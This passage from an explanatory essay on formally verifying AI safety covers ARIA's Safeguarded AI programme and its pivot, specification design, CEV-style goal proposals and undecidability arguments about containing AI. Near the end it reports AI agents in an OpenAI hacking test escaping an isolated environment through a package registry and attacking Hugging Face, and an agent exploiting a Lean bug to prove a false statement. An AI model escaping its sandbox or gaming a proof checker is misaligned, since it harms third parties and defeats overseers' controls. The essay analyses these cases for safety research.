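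He also doubted that a proof about a machine would persuade anyone who had not built it. A buyer can check every line of a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the machine on the bench has the circuits the proof describes, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. This is a good objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' claim that parties who barely trust each other could rely on such certificates. Answering it would require inspections and tamper-proof hardware, which somebody would also have to build and verify.

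A commenter on Dickson's essay accused him of attacking a proposal that nobody had made. The commenter was right about one part of the 2024 framework, which mentions synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the human body, although a proof about the list wouldn't cover a virus that nobody has seen before. But Dickson was right about another proposal, in which Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a set limit, using a world model of the relationship between molecules and disease.

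Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write as if they do, but Dalrymple and colleagues allow a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson thought it reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates, as bridge engineers do, but would not call the results guarantees. The bridge example can support either side. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

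"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" anticipates the objection that the world is too complex to model. It replies that a world model can include its own uncertainty, but this helps only with the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. It also argues that every other safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that may be false. That is true, but it better justifies trying the approach than calling the result "guaranteed".

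Their other answer is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if AI can be that dangerous, good enough models must be possible. But the AI's picture might be stored in a neural network that no person can read. The AI also needs to predict the outcome of only the one plan it has chosen, whereas a verifier has to be right about every plan it approves.

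Ben Goertzel had worried that physicists might revise the laws of physics on which a safety proof relied, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him to support its claim that nobody could prove a safe system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues replied that today's theories appear completely accurate within certain limits, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those limits. They conceded that physics alone will not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Dickson objected that they had left gathering such facts to a footnote, even though it is often the most expensive part of building a model.

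Tegmark and Omohundro expected advanced AI to make all of this feasible. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems but saw no sign that it would soon supply the missing models and measurements. Experts had already spent millions of hours on those, so he doubted that even many more workers of human ability would be enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues had thanked for feedback on their paper, was also sceptical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), he said he liked formal verification and wanted a mix of approaches, but thought many papers overstated what it could do.

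### ARIA changes course

The main practical test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed it and set out its aims in a thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), researchers would use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the method in one domain by the end of the programme, perhaps balancing the electricity grid or managing a supply chain. ARIA also hoped that a successful demonstration would help build a political consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

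The programme had three strands. The first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, the second would develop the machine learning, and the third would apply the results. ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million for the machine learning, and paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

ARIA never chose a winner. In an interview of 28 November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop would probably soon arrive without it. He had told colleagues that ARIA was more likely than not to select nobody, and its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

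ARIA then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This undermined the gatekeeper more than any difficulty with proofs did, because a gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot easily use the same AI without it. Teams that already had funding could finish their work, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates.

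Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), published in May, moved the £18 million into tools that AI agents could use to produce verified software and models, and made cybersecurity the first application. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

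Cybersecurity has a precedent that grid balancing lacks. In an earlier American military programme called HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carried people. Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they used to send over private wires. The world model for a firewall can consist largely of computers and messages, which people designed and can describe exactly. The proof would show that no unauthorised message gets through, but not that an authorised AI keeps the power on.

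It is fair to call this a retreat. In 2024 the programme set out to show that a powerful AI could run something physical under a guarantee, and to persuade governments to require such guarantees. By 2026 it was starting with code, which is roughly where Dickson had said formal verification would be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues had also recommended projects such as secure logins in 2024, but as early successes on the way to something larger. Ammann still planned to pursue the larger aim later, including systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

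Faster AI progress explains the cancelled machine-learning strand well, because there was little point in paying a team to build what other companies were about to release. It explains the change of aim less well. More capable AI makes a gatekeeper more desirable, and ARIA gave up on early agreement because events were moving too fast. Neither decision shows that a guarantee for a whole system is impossible. ARIA stopped before any team had tried to build the full gatekeeper, so it did not properly test Dickson's prediction.

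ARIA invited proposals until 1 July 2026 from teams that would build verified security software and from a team that would attack it. It later updated its *Safeguarded AI* page to say that it would announce the winners in the coming months, and opened a further call, with no fixed deadline, for teams working in eight-week cycles. A central group of testers will try to break each system, so the results should show whether the proofs left out anything an attacker can use.

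Ammann's thesis also lists questions that the programme has not settled, including how far people can rely on the AI agents that will do most of the work, since their usefulness depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". Tegmark and Omohundro had promised proofs that anyone could check, even if the AI that produced them was untrustworthy. A checker can reject a bad proof from a dishonest AI, but it cannot detect an omission from a specification that the same AI helped to write.

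## Who writes the specification, and how can it be checked?

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order". A proof assistant would certify a routine that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The programmer can add "and contains the same items as the input", but if "the same items" ignores repeats, the routine may turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and lose a number. The rule should therefore say that each number appears as many times in the output as in the input. The programmer can then prove that for each input exactly one output satisfies the specification, so there is no need to look for further omissions.

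The same approach works badly for "do not harm people". A machine that never does anything injures nobody, so, like the empty list, it satisfies the rule without being useful. Adding "and do your job" makes the machine useful, but a surgical robot's job requires cutting people, which the rule forbids. The rule could allow injuries that the patient agrees to, but the robot might then talk a frightened patient into an operation she doesn't need, and it would have to let an unconscious one bleed to death. "Allow whatever the patient would agree to if she understood the facts" handles both cases better, but it requires the robot to work out what someone would think in a situation that never arises.

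The repairs to the sorting rule refer only to the numbers in two lists, while the repairs to the harm rule rely on consent and understanding, which are about as hard to define as harm. A proof assistant does not solve this problem, which Hibbard raised in 2003 about the word "good".

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify, though nobody has proved that a short definition of harm is impossible. They recommended ideal preference theories, which define value by what people would want under better conditions. The last version of the surgical rule was already a small theory of this kind.

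Writing down the values people have now could also prevent moral progress. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that the ancient Greeks had handed control of the future to machines and coded in their own values, at a time when slavery was acceptable. To leave room for moral progress, they suggested giving machines an algorithm for working out what our values would be if we knew more and were wiser. This is the idea behind CEV, and two later projects tried to write the algorithm down.

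### MetaEthical.AI

In 2019 June Ku published a goal for AI, written as a computer program. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she called it "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, an idealized agent that needs unlimited computing power. The program takes a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it, and returns a utility function.

The program begins by working out what each brain believes and wants. If a person called Fred asks for box A, he may want a diamond and believe that A contains one, or he may want to avoid diamonds and believe that B contains one. His choice fits both explanations, so the program considers how his brain would respond to every possible input, such as being told where the diamond is. It looks for a description of Fred's beliefs and preferences that matches the causal structure of his brain, summarises its behaviour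 compactly and makes him as reasonable as possible. To connect his thoughts to the world, it starts from sensations, which refer to themselves, and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them.

The program then considers the ways Fred's thinking might continue and combines the values he would reach. A continuation counts for more if it satisfies Fred's own standards for making decisions, such as his belief that hatred never justifies killing. It should also avoid distorting his values in unrelated ways. Finally, the program translates everyone's values into preferences about events in the world and picks a compromise. Ku's later post, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, compares this compromise to a centre of gravity between people's utility functions.

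Ku's program is much more exact than the 2004 essay, which said only that the AI would do "something complicated" with its knowledge of Fred's brain. Ku wrote it in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory, so a compiler could check it for errors. But nobody can run it on real people, because nobody has the inputs. About 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier ones, since code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

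A commenter welcomed the work as progress but expected some of its functions to need calculations that nobody knows how to do. Ku asked for an example and said the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, which she thought a finite approximation could replace. She said the rest should be computable, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The commenter pointed to the step that maps each brain to "its rational self's values" and asked whether she was assuming detailed emulations of human brains. Ku said she more or less was. Another commenter thought the approach was unworkable in practice but might, like AIXI, serve as a model of the ideal.

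The proposal was exact enough for readers to find specific faults in it. One reader noticed that the compromise between people depended on how the program listed the possible outcomes. Suppose someone ranks tea above ten kinds of coffee, and all of them above water. Tea is then eleven places above water. If everyone agrees that the ten coffees are the same drink, tea is only two places above water, although nobody's tastes have changed. According to the later summary's discussion, Ku accepted the criticism and planned to have people rank gambles instead. Someone who would give up a certain coffee for a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of water shows how strongly they prefer tea.

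In the same discussion, Ku said she was taking the world's "ontology" as given, meaning the kinds of things it contains. This was the obstacle for MIRI's diamond-maker, because nothing in its world model was labelled "carbon". Under a third post, *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she said that she wanted to define the goal as correctly as philosophy allows, and that a scaled-down AI could pursue it with approximations.

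Ku hoped that someone who disagreed with one component could replace it with another philosophical theory. For example, a critic might drop the rule that makes Fred as reasonable as possible. The original and revised programs would then recommend different futures, and both would compile. The compiler can show that a definition is unambiguous, but people would still have to argue about which program describes what we ought to do.

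### QACI

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the European non-profit Orthogonal, proposed QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval") as a way to avoid reading values out of brains. Suppose that on Monday a volunteer opens a file containing a question, and on Friday she saves her answer. The AI must work out what she would have saved if the file had contained a different question.

The key question is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The volunteer's imagined answer must be a mathematical function that scores every action available to the AI from 0 to 1. It can include further questions to imagined versions of herself, so she does not have to finish the job in a week. The AI then takes one action it expects to score highly.

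Most of the mathematics in Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* specifies which file the AI should imagine changing. The definition starts from every computable universe and searches each one for two short programs. One splits the state of the world into the contents of the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with different contents. Simple, fast programs get more weight, as do altered worlds whose past closely resembles the real one. The match closest in time takes priority, so that an attacker cannot take over the search by making more copies of the file.

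Two large datasets, one recorded before the question and one after, help to identify our universe and the right week. The answer has to begin with a long code calculated from the question and the answer together, so that the search can identify it.

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* argues that QACI is easier to specify than a diamond-maker. A diamond-maker needs a definition of diamond that still holds after new discoveries in physics, whereas QACI only has to locate data that a person has read or written. But QACI gives that person all the power. If they wanted the universe to contain as much diamond as possible, QACI would define that as the AI's goal.

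QACI specifies which volunteer to ask and leaves the values to her. The question, encoded as zero-padded text, still contains the word "good", and she has to decide what it means.

Nobody could run the definition as written, because it adds up contributions from every possible universe. Leake and Persson assumed an AI that could make good guesses about the total. It would probably have to be far more capable than a person before its guesses were useful, so the idea is hard to test on a weak system first. They believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they used a special symbol for "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". The symbol appears where the AI combines different scorings, for which they offered either a simple average or a bargaining method that might prevent threats between scorings.

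Readers found the mathematics hard to follow. One complained that the post was heavy on maths and light on explaining its purpose, and asked what QACI stood for. Another made flashcards to explain the post, and reported that someone had found them easier to understand than the post. *Orthogonal* announced the organisation with QACI as its foremost agenda, and the organisation expected significant progress within "months to years". If few people can read an exact definition, those outside the project can't check it much more easily than a vague one.

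### Programming what people would have valued

In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly* (2020), the philosophers Robert Boyles and Jeremiah Joaquin objected to Muehlhauser and Bostrom's suggestion that machines could work out what our values would have been. They argued that programmers would have to supply infinitely many "if" conditions, because a person might have known or thought about endlessly many things. They also doubted that anyone could say what the ideal values are, and saw no clear connection between the "if" conditions and those values.

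The argument from infinity is weak against both Ku's program and QACI, because each describes a general procedure. Such a procedure can cover infinitely many cases without listing them, just as the sorting specification covers every possible list. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an everyday example. You go to fetch a friend some orange juice and find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you imagine your friend would want it if they knew what you know. You worked this out by adding one fact to your idea of your friend, without listing everything they might not know.

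The infinity becomes a problem again when a computer has to carry out the procedure, because Ku's program examines a brain's response to every possible input, which no real machine can do. Anyone building an approximation would have to choose which facts and arguments to try, and in what order. If Fred would end up with different values after reading the same ten books in a different order, whoever chose the order has partly chosen his values.

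Ku uses each person's own standards, and QACI uses a volunteer. Neither project lists the ideal values, so Boyles and Joaquin's doubt about finding them does not apply directly. But choosing Ku's method over QACI, or one volunteer over another, requires an ethical judgement that someone has to make before the mathematics begins.

Their doubt about the connection between the conditions and the values is the hardest to answer. Their references include a chapter from a book on David Hume's claim that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. Someone who enjoys cruelty and learns more about people may only become better at hurting them. If he approves of cruelty by his own standards, it is unclear why Ku's program would remove it, and a cruel volunteer could write a scoring for QACI that favors cruelty.

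Ku replies that working out what our own standards imply is what "should" means. This is a serious position in philosophy, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom noted that philosophers had wrestled with similar ideas for decades. But her program starts from this position, so running it could not show that the position is right.

### Trying to break a specification

Engineers usually specify a narrow property rather than a theory of value, then test whether they have written it down correctly. *Intent Formalization* (2026), by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, surveys ways to do this for code written by AI. It gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). A language model will write fluent code for one of these readings. Only the user knows which is right, so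 a computer cannot check a specification against the user's intention without asking.

Examples can still expose many mistakes in a specification. A specification should accept outputs that the user says are correct, which Lahiri calls soundness, and reject incorrect ones, which Lahiri calls completeness. To estimate completeness, a program takes correct outputs, changes them to make them incorrect, and counts how often the specification rejects them. For example, when the sorting rules are tested on the input 2, 1, 2, all three accept the correct output, 1, 2, 2.

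| Damaged output | "In order" | "In order, same items, ignoring repeats" | "In order, each item as often as in the input" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 1, 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 1, 2, 3 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Damage noticed | 25% | 75% | 100% |

The percentages depend on the kind of damage the tester does. If the tester had only shuffled the numbers, "in order" would have scored 100% and nobody would have noticed the empty list. Lahiri therefore wants the damage to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

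Experts can miss the same kind of hole. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An automated check found that an empty result always satisfies it. The corrected version requires the result to contain an element if and only if both lists do. Across the full set of specifications, the automated checks found three wrong labels and two copy-and-paste inconsistencies, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

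Some questions about a specification have to go to the user. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and shows the user a possible output to accept or reject. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, it may show 2, 2 as the output for 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3. If the user rejects this, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder's help. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but answering a few yes-or-no questions takes little effort compared with a proof.

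Results on larger programs are more modest. Researchers had language models write conditions that a program's output should satisfy, then tested those conditions on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed. Another system, 3DGen, turned written internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network data formats. A compiler then used the descriptions to produce provably correct code for reading those formats. In that case, the engineers who wrote the standards had already worked out what counts as a valid message. Lahiri says it is still unclear what a condition on the output would mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

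An engineer can test rules for AI agents in a similar way. To test the earlier rule about checking a customer's identity before a refund, a tester deliberately builds a broken agent that checks Alice's identity and then sends Bob's refund to a thief. This agent satisfies the rule, so the rule needs the words "the same customer". *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes developing specifications for agents more generally, since today's agents have only partial ones. It would allow some conditions to be expressed in natural language. An engineer could then write a condition such as "the reply is not misleading", but a person or a program would have to judge each reply, and the judge's mistakes would become part of the specification.

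### Who answers for everyone?

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that AI agents attach a proof to each important action. It translates a policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "These two numbers are equal" becomes the square of their difference, and "and" becomes addition. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches the order and the supplier's number matches the one on file. If the order was for £500 and the invoice is for £510 from the right supplier, the total is 10² + 0² = 100, so the policy forbids the payment.

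As with proof-carrying code, the company would only have to check the proof, or certificate, and cryptography could keep the data behind it private.

But if a dishonest employee placed the order, the invoice may match it exactly and the certificate will be valid. Gabbay says that a certificate does not prove that the policy reflects safety, legal or ethical requirements. He writes that this gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone", and leaves it to governance and risk management. The certificate also does not show that the software translating the policy into arithmetic is free of bugs.

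TiCoder could ask one user because that user wanted the program, but questions about harm can involve several people. If a hospital wants to know whether a robot may restrain a confused patient who is trying to leave, the patient, the nurse and the family may disagree, and none of them has the authority to answer for everyone.

ARIA's revised programme includes research on this problem. Ammann expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, people will have to place most of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that help people state requirements they have never put into words, and that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In another strand, the people affected by a system would deliberate about acceptable risks, and their preferences would be combined using mathematical bargaining methods.

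To combine them, someone has to choose a method and decide how much weight each group gets. Suppose a hospital wants the yearly risk of a blackout to stay below one in a million, while a group of householders would accept one in 10,000 for lower bills. Averaging the two probabilities gives about one in 20,000. Averaging the powers of ten gives one in 100,000, which is five times stricter. Ku's centre of gravity and QACI's unfinished rule for combining scorings needed the same kind of choice.

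Ammann describes these as open challenges, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. She writes that if the work succeeds, the specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That is nearly CEV's aim, but applied to limited matters such as the blackout risk of one power grid. The people affected could read the risk figure, object to it and have it changed.

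## Do theorems about undecidability rule out proving an AI safe?

Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of harm, someone would still have to find out whether a particular AI will cause any. Some researchers argue that no reliable method for this can exist. Their argument rests on Alan Turing's 1936 theorem about the simpler question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever.

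Running a program shows whether it will stop only if it does. A program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input.

Suppose someone has written such a program, called H. Anyone could then write a contrary program that gives H its own code, then loops forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author can always make the catalogue wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite.

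### From stopping to causing harm

Now suppose that someone offers a perfect safety checker, which reads any program and reports whether running it will ever harm anyone. Take any program M, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run M in isolation, so that it cannot affect anything outside the computer.
2. Delete a hospital's patient records.

The new program reaches the second instruction only if M stops, so it is harmful if M stops and harmless if M runs forever. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether M stops. Since M could be any program, such a checker would solve Turing's problem, so it cannot exist.

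For example, M could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A perfect safety checker would then settle a question that mathematicians have worked on since 1742 by analysing a few lines of code.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result. If a yes-or-no question is about what programs compute, and the answer is not the same for every program, then no program can answer it correctly in all cases. For example, no program can always determine whether a given program accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is.

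*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that Rice's theorem does not directly cover harm a program does while it is running. Two programs can compute the same answer even though one of them emails a stranger's bank details halfway through. The paper therefore uses the two-instruction argument, in which a program first runs M and then does something harmful. It states that the argument assumes at least one harmful program exists, and that running M first neither causes harm nor prevents the harm that follows.

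### Does the argument apply to a superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the argument to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They assumed such a machine could simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They called a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when its program would do harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need the perfect checker, so they concluded that nobody can compute how to contain a superintelligence.

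They also rejected using only simpler programs that people can verify. That might work for scheduling trains, they wrote, but a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input.

The paper received a lot of press coverage, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) thought many of the summaries were misleading. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers only need to judge the program they are about to run, and they can write it so that it is easy to judge.

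CSER also challenged the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. It argued that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Designers could likewise build an AI that does not execute arbitrary code. This reply is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write programs and run them on ordinary computers.

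A better reply is to accept the assumption and point out that a machine can be unpredictable in general and still have particular properties that people can prove. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but if someone removes its network hardware, no program will make it send an email. The shield that kept the water tank below 100 litres also worked whatever the agent computed. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof about seL4, the core of an operating system, that holds whatever programs run on top of it.

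The definition of "containable" is also strict. The control strategy must let the machine act whenever acting is harmless, so it can never refuse out of caution. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but it allows one that approves a program only when it has found a proof that the program is harmless, and refuses all the others. Such a checker refuses some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one.

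Alfonseca and colleagues conceded part of this in 2021. Their first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), did not mention approximate solutions. The published version allows for them and gives the best case as an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But a cautious checker can make all of its errors by refusing safe programs, which makes it less useful but doesn't kill anyone.

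Alfonseca and colleagues used the "busy beaver" problem as an illustration, and a case they described as open has since been proved. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. They reported that about 40 programs with five internal states each seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case and checked the result with the proof assistant Rocq. There is still no method that works for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the methods have to grow more complicated without limit as the programs get larger.

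### Programs designed for proof

A finite proof can cover a program that never stops. The usual technique, which Kang and Kim describe, is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose both lights at a junction start red, and the controller turns a light green only if the other one is red. The invariant is that at most one light is green. It holds at the start, and if it holds before a step, it holds after it. By checking only the starting state and what one step can do, the engineer has proved that both lights will never be green at once, however long the controller runs.

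Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties and making sure that the finished system always stops. An ordinary neural network always stops because it has a fixed number of layers. If its input is always *L* bits long, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, though, the number of possible inputs has 7,399 digits.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter that works much like a shield. A second program, the judge, replaces any output it rejects with a fixed acceptable one, so the combined system meets the judge's criteria by construction. However, every answer takes longer and some become useless. Somebody also has to write the judge, which they call the main difficulty in practice.

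The guarantee no longer holds when the network becomes an agent that keeps acting on its own results. The judge may approve each output separately, but it was never defined for the whole sequence, which may have no end. One remedy is a counter that halts the agent after a fixed number of steps. Another is a utility function with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward.

Suppose no reward is worth more than 100 points, and the charge starts at 1 point and doubles every hour. After seven hours it is 128 points, so no reward is worth continuing for. This would have stopped the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, which flooded the house because nobody could tell it that the cauldron was full, but it would also stop a research project that needs three months. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues,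 2024), acknowledges that the charge would reduce the system's capabilities "in the time-domain". The charge also has no effect unless the agent really maximises the utility function that includes it, whereas an external counter works regardless.

Making every program stop does not by itself remove the undecidability. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs another program M for *n* steps, and does harm only if M has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether any input makes it do harm requires deciding whether M ever stops. Melo and colleagues' claim holds for inputs of a fixed size, because there are only finitely many to check.

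A limit of 10³⁰ steps would sacrifice nothing, because no computer will ever reach it, but it would not make checking every case practical. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2^1,000,000. Even 2⁸⁰ cases would take a computer 38 million years at a billion cases a second, so designers have to make a system very small to check it exhaustively.

An invariant avoids this drawback, but designers can then use only programs for which someone can find an invariant. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that such restrictions would make an AI useless for the hardest problems, while CSER thought that the problems people care about are not arbitrary. Neither side measured how much usefulness would be lost, which is a question for experiments rather than for Turing's theorem.

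### Unprovable, unaffordable and unproved

Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns machines with unlimited memory. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has eight billion bits and therefore a finite number of possible states. With enough time, someone could trace what happens from each state, but there are far too many to do this in practice, since their number has about 2.4 billion digits. Kang and Kim conclude that the number of states is effectively infinite, and that only a proof that avoids going through them one by one can help.

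Some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given formal system. Let T be a system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and suppose a program goes through T's proofs one by one and does harm only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove that the program is safe. A stronger system can, just as an agent using a stronger system could trust a successor using T. An engineer is unlikely to write such a program except to illustrate this limit.

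In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that the problem is much more common. Hasan treats an AI's decision as a record of the input, the output and the policy the AI has to obey. The record's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan concludes that no fixed formal system can certify every valid record once the records are complex enough.

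The theorem behind this claim is sound. Suppose a reliable system could prove that a certain record obeys the policy and that no program of a million bits or fewer can print it. Then a program of perhaps 10,000 bits could search the system's proofs for the first one of that kind and print the record, which contradicts what the system proved.

But Hasan's conclusion about safety does not follow, because the theorem only prevents the system from proving both statements together. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 30 miles an hour, and the record holds a million speed readings with no pattern, all below 30. A computer can prove that the car obeyed by comparing each reading with 30. The system cannot prove that the readings have no shorter description, but it doesn't need to prove that to show that the car stayed below the limit.

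As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to every decision. This would not help if the conclusion were right, because the proof would have to be valid in the same system that supposedly cannot certify the decision. A better reason to attach proofs is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which is the idea behind proof-carrying code.

Arguments from these theorems to AI in general are still appearing. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in unpredictable ways. That may be true of some of its behaviour, but it does not show that any particular safety property is among the unpredictable parts. It helps to separate several tasks that people describe as "proving an AI safe":

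| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Sort every possible program into harmful and harmless | Impossible, because it would solve the halting problem |
| Prove in T that no search will find a contradiction in T | Impossible in T if T is consistent, but possible in a stronger system |
| Check every state of a computer with one gigabyte of memory | Possible in principle, but unaffordable |
| Prove that the core of an operating system meets its specification | Done |
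| Prove that a current language model will never help anyone make a weapon | Unproved, with no exact specification and no verifier that can handle the whole model |

### Why an exploit is easier to confirm than its absence

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated computer environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI, many with proofs that the proof assistant Lean could check. Kang and Kim argue that in both cases the AI proposed candidates, another program tested them, and the ones that worked were kept.

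The difference is in the kind of statement people wanted to establish. Logicians call "This theorem has a proof" a Σ₁ statement, a claim that at least one example exists, so a single checked proof settles it. "This system has no exploit" is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every case. No number of failed attacks can prove it, though a single exploit would show that the system is unsafe.

A more capable AI will try the promising attacks sooner, but its failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Kang and Kim prove that if a program decides in advance how many attacks to try on each system, it will report "no exploit found" for infinitely many unsafe systems. If the program made only finitely many such mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a table, producing the perfect checker that Turing's theorem rules out.

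Kang and Kim go too far in saying that a system that has passed every test is "assured of nothing" about the next input. If an engineer draws 10,000 inputs at random and finds no failure, the failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way is probably below 0.03%. They reach their conclusion by defining assurance so that only a proof counts. That definition suits security better than everyday reliability, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

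A proof that the system has no exploit would settle the matter, and looking for that proof is again a search for a single example. Even then, Kang and Kim say that the proof guarantees the safety of the deployed system only if four conditions hold:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The formal system is consistent.
- The mathematical definition of safety matches what people mean by it.
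- The deployed system can do nothing that the mathematical model of it cannot do.

The "trusted base" is the engineering term for everything that must be correct for a proof to be reliable. It includes the proof checker, which can have bugs. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used checker, fixed several bugs that let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove a false statement in two different ways.

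Consistency is enough for the second condition because an exploit is a finite event. If the system proved "there is no exploit" when there was one, tracing the exploit step by step would give a proof, in the same system, that the exploit works. The system would then be inconsistent. Proving consistency requires relying on a stronger system, but all proofs in the same system share this one assumption, and mathematicians have studied it for a century.

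Kang and Kim attribute the July failure to the fourth condition. The tests treated the environment's package registry as a way to download software, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof based on the same assumption about the registry would not have prevented the escape.

### How much would people and AI have to tell each other?

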